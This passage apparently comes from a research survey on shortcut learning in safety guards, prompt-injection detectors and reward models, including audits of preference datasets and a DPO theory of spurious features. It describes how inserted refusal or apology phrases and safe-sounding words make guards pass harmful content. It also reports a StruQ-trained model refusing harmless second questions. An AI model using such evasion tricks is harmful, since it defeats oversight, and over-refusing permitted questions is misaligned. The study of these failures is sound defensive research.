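When a refusal phrase was added, WildGuard missed more than half of the harmful responses it had previously caught. Adding control sentences instead reversed its verdict on only two responses, so the effect comes from the refusal rather than from extra text alone.

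The effect varies widely between guards. Refusals had little more effect than the controls on the two guards trained on Aegis2 data. The same is true of LlamaGuard3-8B and Qwen3Guard-8B, where the gap of about two points is roughly six responses.

More complete refusals caused WildGuard to fail more often. A fragment that mentioned the request without declining it caused no failures. The failure rate was 4.6% with a bare statement of inability, 21.4% with a full refusal, and 37.7% with the same refusal preceded by an apology. WildGuard evidently responds to something closer to the meaning of a refusal than to any single word.

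Other refusal wordings also cause failures. With six refusal sentences instead of three, GuardReasoner-1B's failure rate rose from 21.7% to 28.1%, while WildGuard's hardly changed, so the three-sentence rate is not an upper limit.

### Position and size

Feng and colleagues also put the refusals in the middle and at the end of responses. The table gives average failure rates for seven guards, leaving out the two trained on Aegis2 data. BeaverTails is a third test set, with 1,733 harmful responses.

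| Test set | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.4% | 7.7% | 12.2% |
| Aegis2 test set | 20.4% | 19.7% | 25.3% |
| BeaverTails | 17.0% | 16.8% | 18.3% |

A refusal phrase does not consistently mislead classifiers more when it opens the response. LlamaGuard3-1B failed on 8% of the Aegis2 test responses when the refusal came first and on 39% when it came last. This makes sense because a classifier processes the whole response before classifying it. The control sentences appeared only at the start, so it is unclear how much of the effect at other positions would come from adding any sentence.

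Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard's failure rate was 6 to 7.5 percentage points higher on average across the first two test sets and all three refusal positions. The pattern did not hold in two cases, one of which was LlamaGuard3 on the Aegis2 test set with the refusal at the start.

### The guard's own refusal label

Five of the guards also label whether a response is a refusal. Mistaking the response for a refusal accounts for only part of the error. When a refusal sentence changed WildGuard's verdict to "unharmful", it also changed the refusal label in 62% of cases, compared with 19% for Qwen3Guard-8B.

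A classifier can also change its refusal label without changing its harm verdict. Based on the published rates, only about 6% of the changes in Qwen3Guard-8B's refusal label came with a change to "unharmful", compared with about half for WildGuard. Qwen3Guard-8B can usually label a response a refusal without also labeling it safe, as the task requires.

### Switching off part of the guard

Feng and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut without changing the guard's weights. They looked for a small set of attention heads and neurons that produce it. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and neurons process the information at each position. The method gives each of these components an on/off switch.

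The switches divide the guard into two parts. Training rewards the retained part for reproducing the guard's normal outputs, and the other part for reproducing its mistaken outputs when a refusal is present. A penalty keeps the second part small:

loss = 10 × (error of the retained part) + (error of the removed part) + 10 × (average share removed).

For most guards, the data consisted of 300 cases in which a refusal had reversed a correct verdict, plus 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliant responses. GuardReasoner needed a different contrast because its written reasoning changes along with its verdict. For each example, the method compared a refusal that had caused a wrong verdict with one that hadn't. The removed components stay at zero after training, which adds no computation when the guard runs.

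Across seven guards, the mean failure rate on WildGuardTest fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The next table shows each guard before and after. Precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, is calculated here from the published recall and F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Guard | Failure rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% → 2.9% | 67% → 72% | 87% → 81% |
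| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% → 11.7% | 74% → 77% | 83% → 76% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% → 8.5% | 76% → 78% | 84% → 83% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 18.1% → 0.4% | 64% → 77% | 70% → 56% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 6.4% → 0.4% | 62% → 77% | 83% → 71% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 8.9% → 0.4% | 77% → 73% | 76% → 73% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 6.0% → 0.0% | 81% → 82% | 77% → 76% |

The average F1 score fell by only 0.3 points, as Feng and colleagues emphasize, but precision fell for every guard, and by more than ten points for both versions of LlamaGuard3. These two guards became more likely to label any response harmful, which would make them harder to fool even if they still used the shortcut. This can't fully explain the improvement, since Qwen3Guard-0.6B improved while its recall fell.

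The repair carried over to new positions and datasets. The switches came from examples with the refusal at the start, but failures also fell when the refusal was in the middle or at the end, and the average failure rate on BeaverTails dropped from 17% to 4%. However, the same three refusals were used both to find the components and to test the repair, so it is unknown how well it works on other phrasings.

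The repair also depends on switching off the right mix of components. In WildGuard, switching off only attention heads left a failure rate of 16%. Switching off only neurons reduced the failure rate to zero, but recall on ordinary responses fell to 30%. GuardReasoner still had a substantial failure rate after the repair.

### Whether the training data are the cause

Adding a refusal sentence changes a guard's verdict, but this result doesn't show where the guard learned to respond to refusals. Feng and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the imbalance in the training data, but they didn't retrain any guard on balanced data, and the guards they compared differ in many ways besides their data.

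Size doesn't explain the advantage of the Aegis2 guards. The 4-billion-parameter Nemotron guard failed far less often than GuardReasoner-8B, although both were trained on written reasoning. But the two GuardReasoner models differ by almost six points despite sharing their training data, so the data can't be the only influence.

It is also unclear why the extra data in Aegis2 would help. The data make safe responses more varied but include no harmful response that contains a refusal. If refusals in Aegis2 are always safe too, a guard could still reduce its loss by treating a refusal as a sign of safety, though that rule would no longer be enough on its own. Counts of refusals by label for Aegis2 would help settle this, but Feng and colleagues don't give them.

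Models not built as guards have a similar bias. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 general-purpose language models which of two responses was safer. In one test, the second response was a copy of the first with an apology in front, so the right answer was a tie. Nine of the 11 models favoured the copy with the apology. For these nine, its net win rate (wins minus losses) ranged from 39 to 97 points and was highest for GPT-4 Turbo. Command R favoured the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

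This suggests that a model can associate apologies with safety before any guard training. A guard might inherit some of this association from its base model, and balanced guard data would then have to overcome it. The bias was much weaker when the two responses differed in more than the apology. In that case, adding an apology to all of one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points. Larger models were not reliably less biased, since Llama-3-70B favoured the apology more than Llama-3-8B did when the responses were otherwise identical.

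Training on Aegis2 doesn't protect guards against every shortcut either. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) studied guards that label prompts. In WildGuard's training data, safe prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones tend to be commands, so question marks and words like "what" and "how" go with the safe label. The researchers took the words most typical of safe prompts in each guard's training data and appended up to 100 of them to 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard then labeled 20 of the prompts safe. NemoGuard-8B, which was trained on Aegis2 and belongs to the guard family that resisted refusals best, labeled 135 safe. Judging by their recall on the unaltered prompts, WildGuard would already have missed about five and NemoGuard about 40, so the added words caused about 15 more misses for WildGuard and about 95 more for NemoGuard.

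The decisive experiment would be to train the same base model twice, once with harmful responses that contain a refusal in the training data and once without them. *HaloGuard 1.0* has the right kind of pairs, but only for prompts, and its guard doesn't label responses. In a version for responses, both members of a pair would contain the same refusal sentence, and only one would follow it with harmful content.

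### Detectors of prompt injection

Shire and Kim (2026) ran such a retraining experiment in *PIDS-Bench* on another kind of safety classifier, the prompt injection detector. Prompt injection attacks try to override the developer's instructions by placing other instructions in a user's message or in a document the model reads. Detectors try to catch such text before it reaches the model. Shire and Kim trained detectors with and without 419 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, kept all other settings the same, and repeated each run five times.

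Their best detector, based on the small language model DeBERTa, had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data but wrongly flagged many harmless prompts about security. Adding examples to its training data cut its error rate from 48.1% to 0.1% on 600 such prompts written for the benchmark in much the same style as those examples, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on 872 harmless prompts from public collections. The original training data clearly caused some of the errors, but the added examples corrected them only on prompts much like the examples themselves. The remaining errors were most common on prompts phrased like instructions, such as a request to play a role. Without the added data, the detector flagged 59% of these and 25% of the rest.

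*InjecGuard* (2024) compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts, picked 113 words typical of attacks, and had language models write harmless prompts containing them. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on harmless prompts containing such words, before and after removing the words. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each detector flagged.

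| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with attack words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues attribute increases of up to 50 points to the attack words, but that figure compares the first two columns, which contain different prompts. The last two columns isolate the effect of the words better. By that comparison, the words account for 30 points in ProtectAI's detector and only 11 in LakeraGuard, which still flagged nearly half of the prompts that lacked them.

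Position mattered more than vocabulary in models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. After training with StruQ, a method that teaches a model to keep instructions separate from data, Llama-3 refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without StruQ training, it refused them 0.5% and 4% of the time. Injected instructions often come late in a prompt, so the model may have learned to reject whatever comes second. Such training is meant to make the model ignore instructions inside retrieved documents, but refusing the second question is a mistake if the user asked both.

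### Guards for agents and probes

In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) studied guards that approve or block the actions of AI agents. Their benchmark wraps injected text in a fixed tag. As a guard, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74.5% of safe actions when the tag appeared in the agent's history and 0.4% when it didn't.

They then replaced the tag with a different one without changing the enclosed text. The share of safe actions that Haiku blocked fell by 16.7 points, compared with 3.1 points when only the spacing changed. The tag's wording therefore had some effect, but much less than the correlation suggested. GPT-5.6 Luna's block rate differed by 10.5 points between safe actions with and without the tag, but replacing the tag had no net effect. The new tag still marked the text as coming from an untrusted source, so the test measured only the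 effect of the tag's wording. It covered only 64 actions, half of them safe.

Probes on a language model's internal activations fail more completely. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B's activations to separate one set of harmful questions from ordinary instructions. It was 99.4% accurate on held-out examples from the same sources, but it detected none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 1.2% of those in AdvBench.

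*The Illusion of Intent* reports a similar collapse after telltale words were removed from the prompts. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no useful evidence left would score about 0.5, so the remaining features must have made this probe usually score harmless prompts above harmful ones.

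## How an audit finds shortcuts in a dataset and in a model

Most of the experiments described so far tested a feature that researchers already suspected might mislead a model, such as length, bold text or a stock apology. Partial-input baselines can detect shortcuts without a suspected feature, but they don't identify the feature responsible. An audit tries to identify the features and find out which of them a trained model uses.

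### Counting features in the Skywork data

The Skywork preference data is a public collection of about 80,000 pairs drawn from several earlier datasets, and many of the strongest open reward models were trained on it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) audited it for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

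One audit labelled the responses in 2,500 pairs, using a program for length and GPT-4o for features such as jargon. A pair helps to measure a preference for a feature only if one response has the feature and the other lacks it. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

To find out how a reward model responds to structure itself, Bharadwaj and colleagues made counterfactual pairs with RATE's double rewriting. The first section gives RATE's definition of an attribute's effect.

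GPT-4o first answers a question. It then rewrites the answer to add the feature, for instance by making it more structured, and rewrites that version to remove the feature. The audit compares only the two rewrites. If GPT-4o fixes typos or smooths sentences whenever it rewrites something, those changes will be in both versions, so their effects should largely cancel.

The side effects of the two rewrites cancel only if they are similar, which is doubtful for some features. For example, GPT-4o was instructed to make answers less vague by going deeper into one aspect, which adds information. The paper's appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery where the instruction for removing structure should be. If this is more than a printing error, the "unstructured" answers may have kept their lists.

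### Skew and miscalibration

The audit covered four reward models trained on the Skywork data, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. For each feature, three people also judged each of 100 counterfactual pairs, and the majority decided. Two measures summarize the results:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the feature,

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently.

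People may have good reasons to like a feature, so a skew of 50% is not necessarily ideal. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compare a model's skew with the human majority's.

The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, the highest rate for any of the five features. But people preferred it about as often, and the models and people disagreed on only about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. The models preferred the version with jargon in only 47.5% of pairs, but the human majority preferred it in 20.9%, and they disagreed on more than half of the pairs. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features.

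The low disagreement rate for structure is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. If a model and a group of people each pick the structured version 89.5% of the time but otherwise choose independently, they will disagree on 2 × 0.895 × 0.105 = 19% of pairs. The observed rate of 15% is only slightly better. The same calculation for jargon gives 49%, so the reward models' choices there were almost no help in predicting which answers people would prefer.

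Miscalibration is also measured with the human majority as the correct answer, so it can't detect a bias that people share with the model. That majority can be unreliable. The published agreement rate for length implies that all three raters gave the same verdict on only about 16% of the pairs with a clear majority. Raters who answered at random would be unanimous on roughly 14% to 25% of such pairs, depending on how often they declared a tie. Some of the models' disagreement with people about length may therefore be noise in the human labels. Agreement was much higher for vagueness, but the three raters were the paper's authors.

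The size of an imbalance in the training data was a poor predictor of miscalibration. Structure had the largest reported imbalance but the lowest miscalibration, while jargon had a small imbalance and one of the highest miscalibration rates. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can amplify subtle artifacts. In the counterfactual pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the preferred response was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a model on data without the imbalances, so the models' preferences may have come partly from the base models.

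Language models used as judges showed some of the same biases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the more sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

### Training against the feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs that reverse the association between feature and label. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, leaving the chosen response and the labels unchanged. In the new pairs, the feature appears only in rejected responses. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the existing reward models further on them, adding some ordinary pairs in two cases.

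Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points for each feature.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
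| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The improvement comes almost entirely from vagueness and jargon, the only two features whose intervals exclude zero. For structure, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The models had preferred structure about as much as people did, and training on the new pairs weakened that preference. The method always trains against the feature, so it makes sense only after an audit has shown that the model's preference for the feature is too strong.

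The new pairs could also contain their own artifact. GPT-4o rewrote every rejected response and none of the chosen ones, so a reward model could partly fit these pairs by giving a low score to anything that reads like a GPT-4o rewrite. The test pairs wouldn't reveal this, because GPT-4o rewrote both versions in each of them. Control pairs in which GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response without adding the feature would show how much of the effect comes from the rewriting.

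### Features written as small programs

An audit that checks a preset list of features can't find shortcuts outside that list. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4o propose the features instead. They showed it training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and asked for up to five superficial patterns per batch. Each pattern came with a one-line Python expression that is true or false for any example, such as whether the hypothesis contains "never" or "not". The patterns can therefore be counted over a whole dataset without further calls to a language model.

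This process produced 625 candidate features from 5,000 examples of MultiNLI, the language-inference dataset. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that each expression matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote those that didn't. Removing duplicates and faulty expressions left 172 features.

The next step was a statistical filter. It measures the association between a feature and a label by the odds ratio,

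odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)],

where p is the share of examples with the feature that have the label, and q is the same share among examples without the feature. A value of 1 means no association. With 172 features and three labels, some associations will look strong by chance, so Ravuru and Srivastava corrected for the number of tests and required an odds ratio of at least 1.5. They then repeated the test on the 30% of examples they had set aside. They also dropped features that were too common or predicted the label poorly, grouped those that tended to occur together, and kept the ten with the highest combined scores.

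### Testing whether a classifier uses them

Ravuru and Srivastava then tested whether BERT and RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI, rely on these ten features. They first looked at examples where a feature pointed to the wrong label, and found that for all ten features, the model predicted this label more often than it did without the feature.

GPT-4o then edited examples to remove the feature while preserving the correct label. A program checked that the feature was gone, and Qwen3-32B labeled the new version without being told the expected label. If an edit failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a feature as used if removing it significantly lowered the model's probability for the associated label, by more than three percentage points on average.

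BERT used nine of the ten features, and RoBERTa used six. The table lists five of them and the average change in BERT's probability, in percentage points.

| Feature | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Change after removal | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
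| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The first three are versions of the word-overlap, length and negation cues that people had found years earlier by studying the data. That is a good sign for the method, although GPT-4o's training data probably included descriptions of these cues, and the model may have reproduced them from there.

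The verdict in the last row is less certain than it appears. Ravuru and Srivastava treat the feature as a strong association that models don't use, but removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing negation did. Only 27 distinct examples remained after editing, compared with 421 for negation. They calculate that the test had about 34% power, so an effect of that size would usually go undetected.

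Imperfect edits could also exaggerate the effects. In a manual check of 50 accepted language-inference edits, five had shifted the correct label slightly, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". A model's prediction should change in response to such a shift. If it changed completely on 10% of the examples, the average would move by up to ten points, which is most of the effect of word overlap. This probably didn't happen for every feature, because RoBERTa received the same edited examples and its probability moved by less than three points for the three features that only BERT used. If the edits had often changed the correct label in those examples, RoBERTa's probability should have moved more.

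The edits also removed several features at once when an example contained more than one, so the measured change is an upper limit on what each feature contributes.

To check the method, Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to two sets of film reviews labelled by sentiment. The filter selected lists of words like "terrible" and "superb", but none of the 13 features with enough examples to test had a significant effect on BERT. They regard this as the correct result, because such words express the sentiment being labelled. The result may also arise because a long negative review usually expresses its sentiment many times, so plenty of evidence remains after one list of words is removed. The test shows that BERT didn't need those particular words, but it may still use them.

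The search was more useful where counting single words misses some shortcuts. In a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, the ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information were all insults. Six of the ten features found by the search contained words for religious, racial or sexual identity, which can lead a classifier to flag harmless comments about those groups. Retraining part of BERT with these features raised its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 64.8% for the single-word features. With a different training method, however, the single-word features did better, at 69.3% against 66.0%.

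### The same search on RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark with six subsets. A feature could now predict either the chosen or the rejected response. The table lists some of the strongest results.

| Subset | Feature | Predicts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Prompt about personal information, refusal phrase in the response | Chosen | 161 |
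| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Safety | Response opens with an apology or refusal | Chosen | 15.6 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |

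The paper's main text gives the odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in general, but its full list of features gives that value for the narrower combination in the first row and 25.5 for apologetic language alone. Rounded to the nearest percent, 100% of the responses with the combined feature in the validation data were chosen. If there were no exceptions, the odds ratio would be infinite, so the 161 probably depends on a correction for small samples and its exact size means little.

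A strong association is also expected here, since the right response to a harmful request is often a refusal. As with the guard-model data in the previous section, the association becomes a problem if the subset has too few cases where a refusal is the wrong answer.

In the Focus subset, 82% of responses over 300 words were rejected. The odds ratio of 6.39 implies that about 42% of shorter responses were rejected. This pattern is the opposite of the known reward-model bias, which favors long answers, although Ravuru and Srivastava say that this part of the search recovers known biases. A reward model that favors long answers would score badly on this subset, while one overcorrected towards short answers would get an inflated score.

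The experiment included no reward model, so its results describe regularities in a benchmark, and whether any model exploits them remains to be tested. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features passed the filter. The subset may have no surface cues, or GPT-4o may not have proposed the right ones.

### Pairs that a reward model has to memorize

The third audit starts from individual pairs. If a reward model has learned a general rule, it can apply the rule to a pair it has never seen. A pair that breaks the rule will come out wrong unless the model has trained on that very pair. Verhoeven and colleagues measured this difference, called counterfactual memorization:

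memorization = P(correct | pair in the training data) − P(correct | pair held out).

P(correct) is the average probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that the reward model gives to the response people chose. If it is 0.95 after training on a pair and 0.40 without it, the memorization score is the difference, 0.55. A score near zero can mean that the model gets the pair right with or without training on it, or that it gets the pair wrong in both cases, so an auditor has to check both probabilities.

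A single reward model can't supply both terms, because each pair is either in its training data or not. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore trained 25 reward models on each dataset, each on a different subset. Every pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. All of one person's pairs were included or held out together, so a model couldn't learn that person's tastes from some pairs and apply them to the held-out ones. The reward models used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They were trained for three passes through the data in order to study memorization, although one pass would have given better accuracy on new pairs.

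The study used two datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people in many countries, who compared answers from 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs from 770 people in India and the United States, and a single language model wrote all its answers.

The researchers then measured 84 features of each response, including length, emotion, politeness and compliance, and added the datasets' information about users and models. They used a small neural network to predict the memorization scores from these features, and a standard attribution method to calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

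The strength of a person's preference was one of the best predictors of memorization. When people strongly preferred one response, the reward models became very confident about that pair after training on it, but did hardly better than usual when it was held out. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization, because a model should be able to handle obvious cases with a general rule and memorize only difficult ones.

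For PRISM, the training partly explains why confidence was higher on pairs with strong preferences, since the loss was designed to produce a wider score gap on those pairs. Community Alignment has no ratings of preference strength, so the researchers estimated it from cases where different people answered the same prompt. The pattern appeared there too, which makes it more convincing.

### What the models memorized and what they overgeneralized

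In PRISM, the most important predictor of memorization was which language model had written each response. The reward models learned to recognize the style of models that people tended to like. When a usually popular model lost a comparison, the reward models often ranked the pair incorrectly unless they had trained on it. The same could happen in any dataset that mixes answers from strong and weak models. A reward model that has learned to favor certain models' styles may incorrectly score responses from a model whose style is new to it.

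Community Alignment may have had a less obvious artifact. The reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education, who made up about 14% of users. Nearly all of these users joined in a second recruitment round that targeted less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or choice of topics, and suspect that the models memorized traits of the recruitment round. But education and recruitment round overlap too closely for the data to separate their effects. Less educated users may instead want different answers, in which case the models failed to learn a real preference.

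Length and compliance influenced the reward models' predictions more on held-out pairs than on training pairs, the opposite of the pattern for memorization. The models applied a general rule that the longer or more compliant response wins, and learned the exceptions individually. In a second analysis, which derived features from the data, the PRISM pairs with the highest memorization scores included some in which people had chosen a very short answer, sometimes a single word.

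This result explains how a reward model can fit its training data well and still have a length bias. The model ranks the exceptions correctly because it has memorized them, so its training accuracy doesn't show that it relies on the rule. It still applies the rule to new responses, which are the only kind a policy produces during reinforcement learning.

Refusals were exceptions of this sort in PRISM. The models readily learned to favour compliance, but had to memorize the cases where people preferred a refusal. In the Safety subset of RewardBench 2, by contrast, refusal phrases strongly predicted the chosen response. A developer who combines helpfulness data with safety data may therefore be combining opposite artifacts, and the result will depend on how well the reward model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

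The results held up reasonably well in a larger model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, with fewer training runs. The memorization scores on PRISM correlated strongly with the original ones, and the same groups of features were the most important.

### What each audit can miss

Bharadwaj and colleagues could find problems only with the five features they had picked, just as RM-Bench tests only the styles its designers chose. The search by Ravuru and Srivastava is wider, but every feature has to fit into a line of code. That is easy for length and bullet points but not for vagueness or the characteristic style of a particular language model, although both were among the most important features in the other two audits. Memorization scores can identify troublesome pairs without a list of features, but explaining the scores requires one, and the features that Verhoeven and colleagues measured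 accounted for only 33% to 39% of the variation in memorization.

Some of the remaining variation is noise, since each held-out probability is an average over just five models. The explanations are also only associations, so a feature that predicts memorization may be a proxy for something else, as education may be for the recruitment round. The two audits based on rewriting come closer to showing cause and effect, but they depend on a language model to change one property of a text without changing the rest.

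These methods differ widely in cost. One full run of the automated search on MultiNLI cost about $9.54 in language model fees, of which $2.42 was for the stages that need no target model. The comparison with human judgment cost roughly $1,200 in payments to raters, at $1 per judgment and 300 judgments for each of four features. The memorization study required training 50 reward models before the check with a larger one, and training that many is impractical as a routine test of a large model.

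### A table of surface balance

A much simpler check, comparing the average chosen response with the average rejected one, would catch many artifacts before training. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) studied whether a reward model that learns to prefer harmful medical or financial advice will also prefer harmful advice on other subjects. They wanted the models to learn from the content of the advice, so they generated the pairs with length and amount of hedging set independently of the label. They published a table comparing the chosen and rejected responses in every dataset. The figures below are averages per response.

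| Training data | Tokens: chosen | Tokens: rejected | Hedge words: chosen | Hedge words: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 221.4 | 235.1 | 5.76 | 5.85 |
| Harmful financial advice | 201.8 | 222.7 | 4.40 | 4.53 |
| Control: politer of two sound answers | 138.5 | 107.2 | 6.05 | 4.43 |

The two harmful datasets were fairly well balanced, but the control wasn't. Its chosen responses were 29% longer and had 37% more hedge words than the rejected ones. In 41% of pairs, the chosen response contained an exclamation mark, which the rejected one never did.

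The imbalance seems to have affected the reward model trained on the control data. The correlation between the difference in its scores for two responses and the difference in their hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26 during training. The trained model also preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of test pairs, up from zero, although its training data contained no harmful advice. Puri and Prakash think the hedging may be responsible, because the harmful responses in their test set contained more hedging than the sound ones. Another possible cause is that the politer answers in the control data were also less specific.

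Such a table takes a few lines of code and doesn't require a language model or human raters. Like theirs, it should include the share of pairs in which the chosen response has more of each feature, because similar averages can hide a consistent preference, as they did for length in HH-RLHF.

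## Why more data of the same kind does not remove a shortcut

If the longer answer wins 58% of 5,000 preference pairs, it will win about 58% of five million pairs collected in the same way. The larger dataset gives a model a more precise estimate of the same imbalance. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) found that the weight DPO gives to such a feature depends on the distribution of the pairs, not their number. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) restates the theory and uses it to choose extra training pairs that weaken the shortcut.

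### Core and spurious features

The theory represents each response y to a prompt x as a list of numbers φ(x, y), made up of core features and spurious features. Core features, such as accuracy, determine how good the response is. Spurious features, such as the number of emojis in a safety warning, correlate with the preference in the training data but don't affect quality.

The policy is log-linear, which means that the logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of its features, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt:

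π(y | x) = exp(θ · φ(x, y)) / Z(x).

In the DPO loss from the first section, Z(x) cancels, and the loss for a pair becomes

loss = −ln σ(w · Δφ), where w = β(θ − θ₀).

Here Δφ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, and θ₀ is the reference model's weights. Each entry of w is the change in reward from one more unit of the corresponding feature. The product w · Δφ is the margin, which is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's.

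Training stops changing the weights when the average gradient is zero. For small margins, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4, with an error below 0.02 for margins up to 1. The average gradient is then

−μ/2 + Σw/4,

where μ is the average of Δφ and Σ contains the average products of its entries. Setting this to zero gives

w = 2Σ⁻¹μ.

With one core feature (c) and one spurious feature (s), this is a pair of equations:

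Σcc × w_c + Σcs × w_s = 2μ_c

Σcs × w_c + Σss × w_s = 2μ_s.

The second moments Σcc and Σss measure how much the two responses in a pair typically differ in each feature. The cross-moment Σcs is positive if the response with more of the core feature also tends to have more of the spurious one.

### Two routes to reliance

Solving for the spurious weight gives

w_s = 2(Σcc × μ_s − Σcs × μ_c) / (Σcc × Σss − Σcs²).

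A spurious feature can therefore acquire weight because winners have more of it than losers on average (μ_s ≠ 0) or because it correlates with the core feature (Σ_cs ≠ 0).

Suppose that the chosen response exceeds the rejected one by 0.4 on average in both features, that both second moments are 1, and that the cross-moment is 0.5. Both weights are then 2 × (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.75 = 0.53, so the spurious feature gets as much weight as the core one. The policy formula divides these rewards by β. At β = 0.1, one extra unit of the spurious feature multiplies the reference model's odds of producing a response rather than an otherwise equal one by exp(5.33) ≈ 207.

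Moya and colleagues call the second route leakage and describe it as weight leaking from core features into spurious ones. This is slightly misleading because the cross-moment has a minus sign in the formula. If winners and losers have equal amounts of the spurious feature on average and the other numbers stay the same, the core weight is 1.07 and the spurious weight is −0.53. The model penalizes the spurious feature to offset the extra reward that responses with it tend to earn through their core features.

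Balancing a dataset by length removes only the first route. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) also notes that cancelling the average difference leaves the leakage in place. In the balanced example, the total correlation between reward and the spurious feature is zero, but adding the feature to an otherwise unchanged response lowers its reward. This could help explain why the newer reward models' scores in *One Bias After Another* hardly correlated with length on open-ended prompts but fell when correct answers were padded. Annotators' dislike of padding could produce the same result.

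The two routes can also cancel. If winners lead by 0.2 in the spurious feature instead of 0.4, its weight is exactly zero, because its correlation with the core feature accounts for the whole lead. Moya and colleagues prove that the weight is nonzero except in such cases, which they treat as coincidences. But the routes cancel exactly whenever annotators respond only to core features available to the model and the spurious feature rises on average in proportion to them. A nonzero weight therefore usually means that the spurious feature predicts the label better than the available core features can explain. Annotators may like the feature itself, as they may like length, or it may carry information about quality that the model's other inputs lack.

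### What a larger sample changes

Both μ and Σ are averages over the distribution that the pairs come from. In the example, the standard error of the average spurious difference is 0.029 with 1,000 pairs and 0.0029 with 100,000. As the number of pairs grows, the estimate converges to 0.4 and the spurious weight to 0.53.

Moya and colleagues split a trained model's shortfall on new data into two parts. The estimation term comes from the finite sample, and their bound on it shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n pairs, apart from a small contribution from regularization. The shift term, which doesn't contain n, is the gap between the best weights for the training distribution and the best weights for the data the model is later used on.

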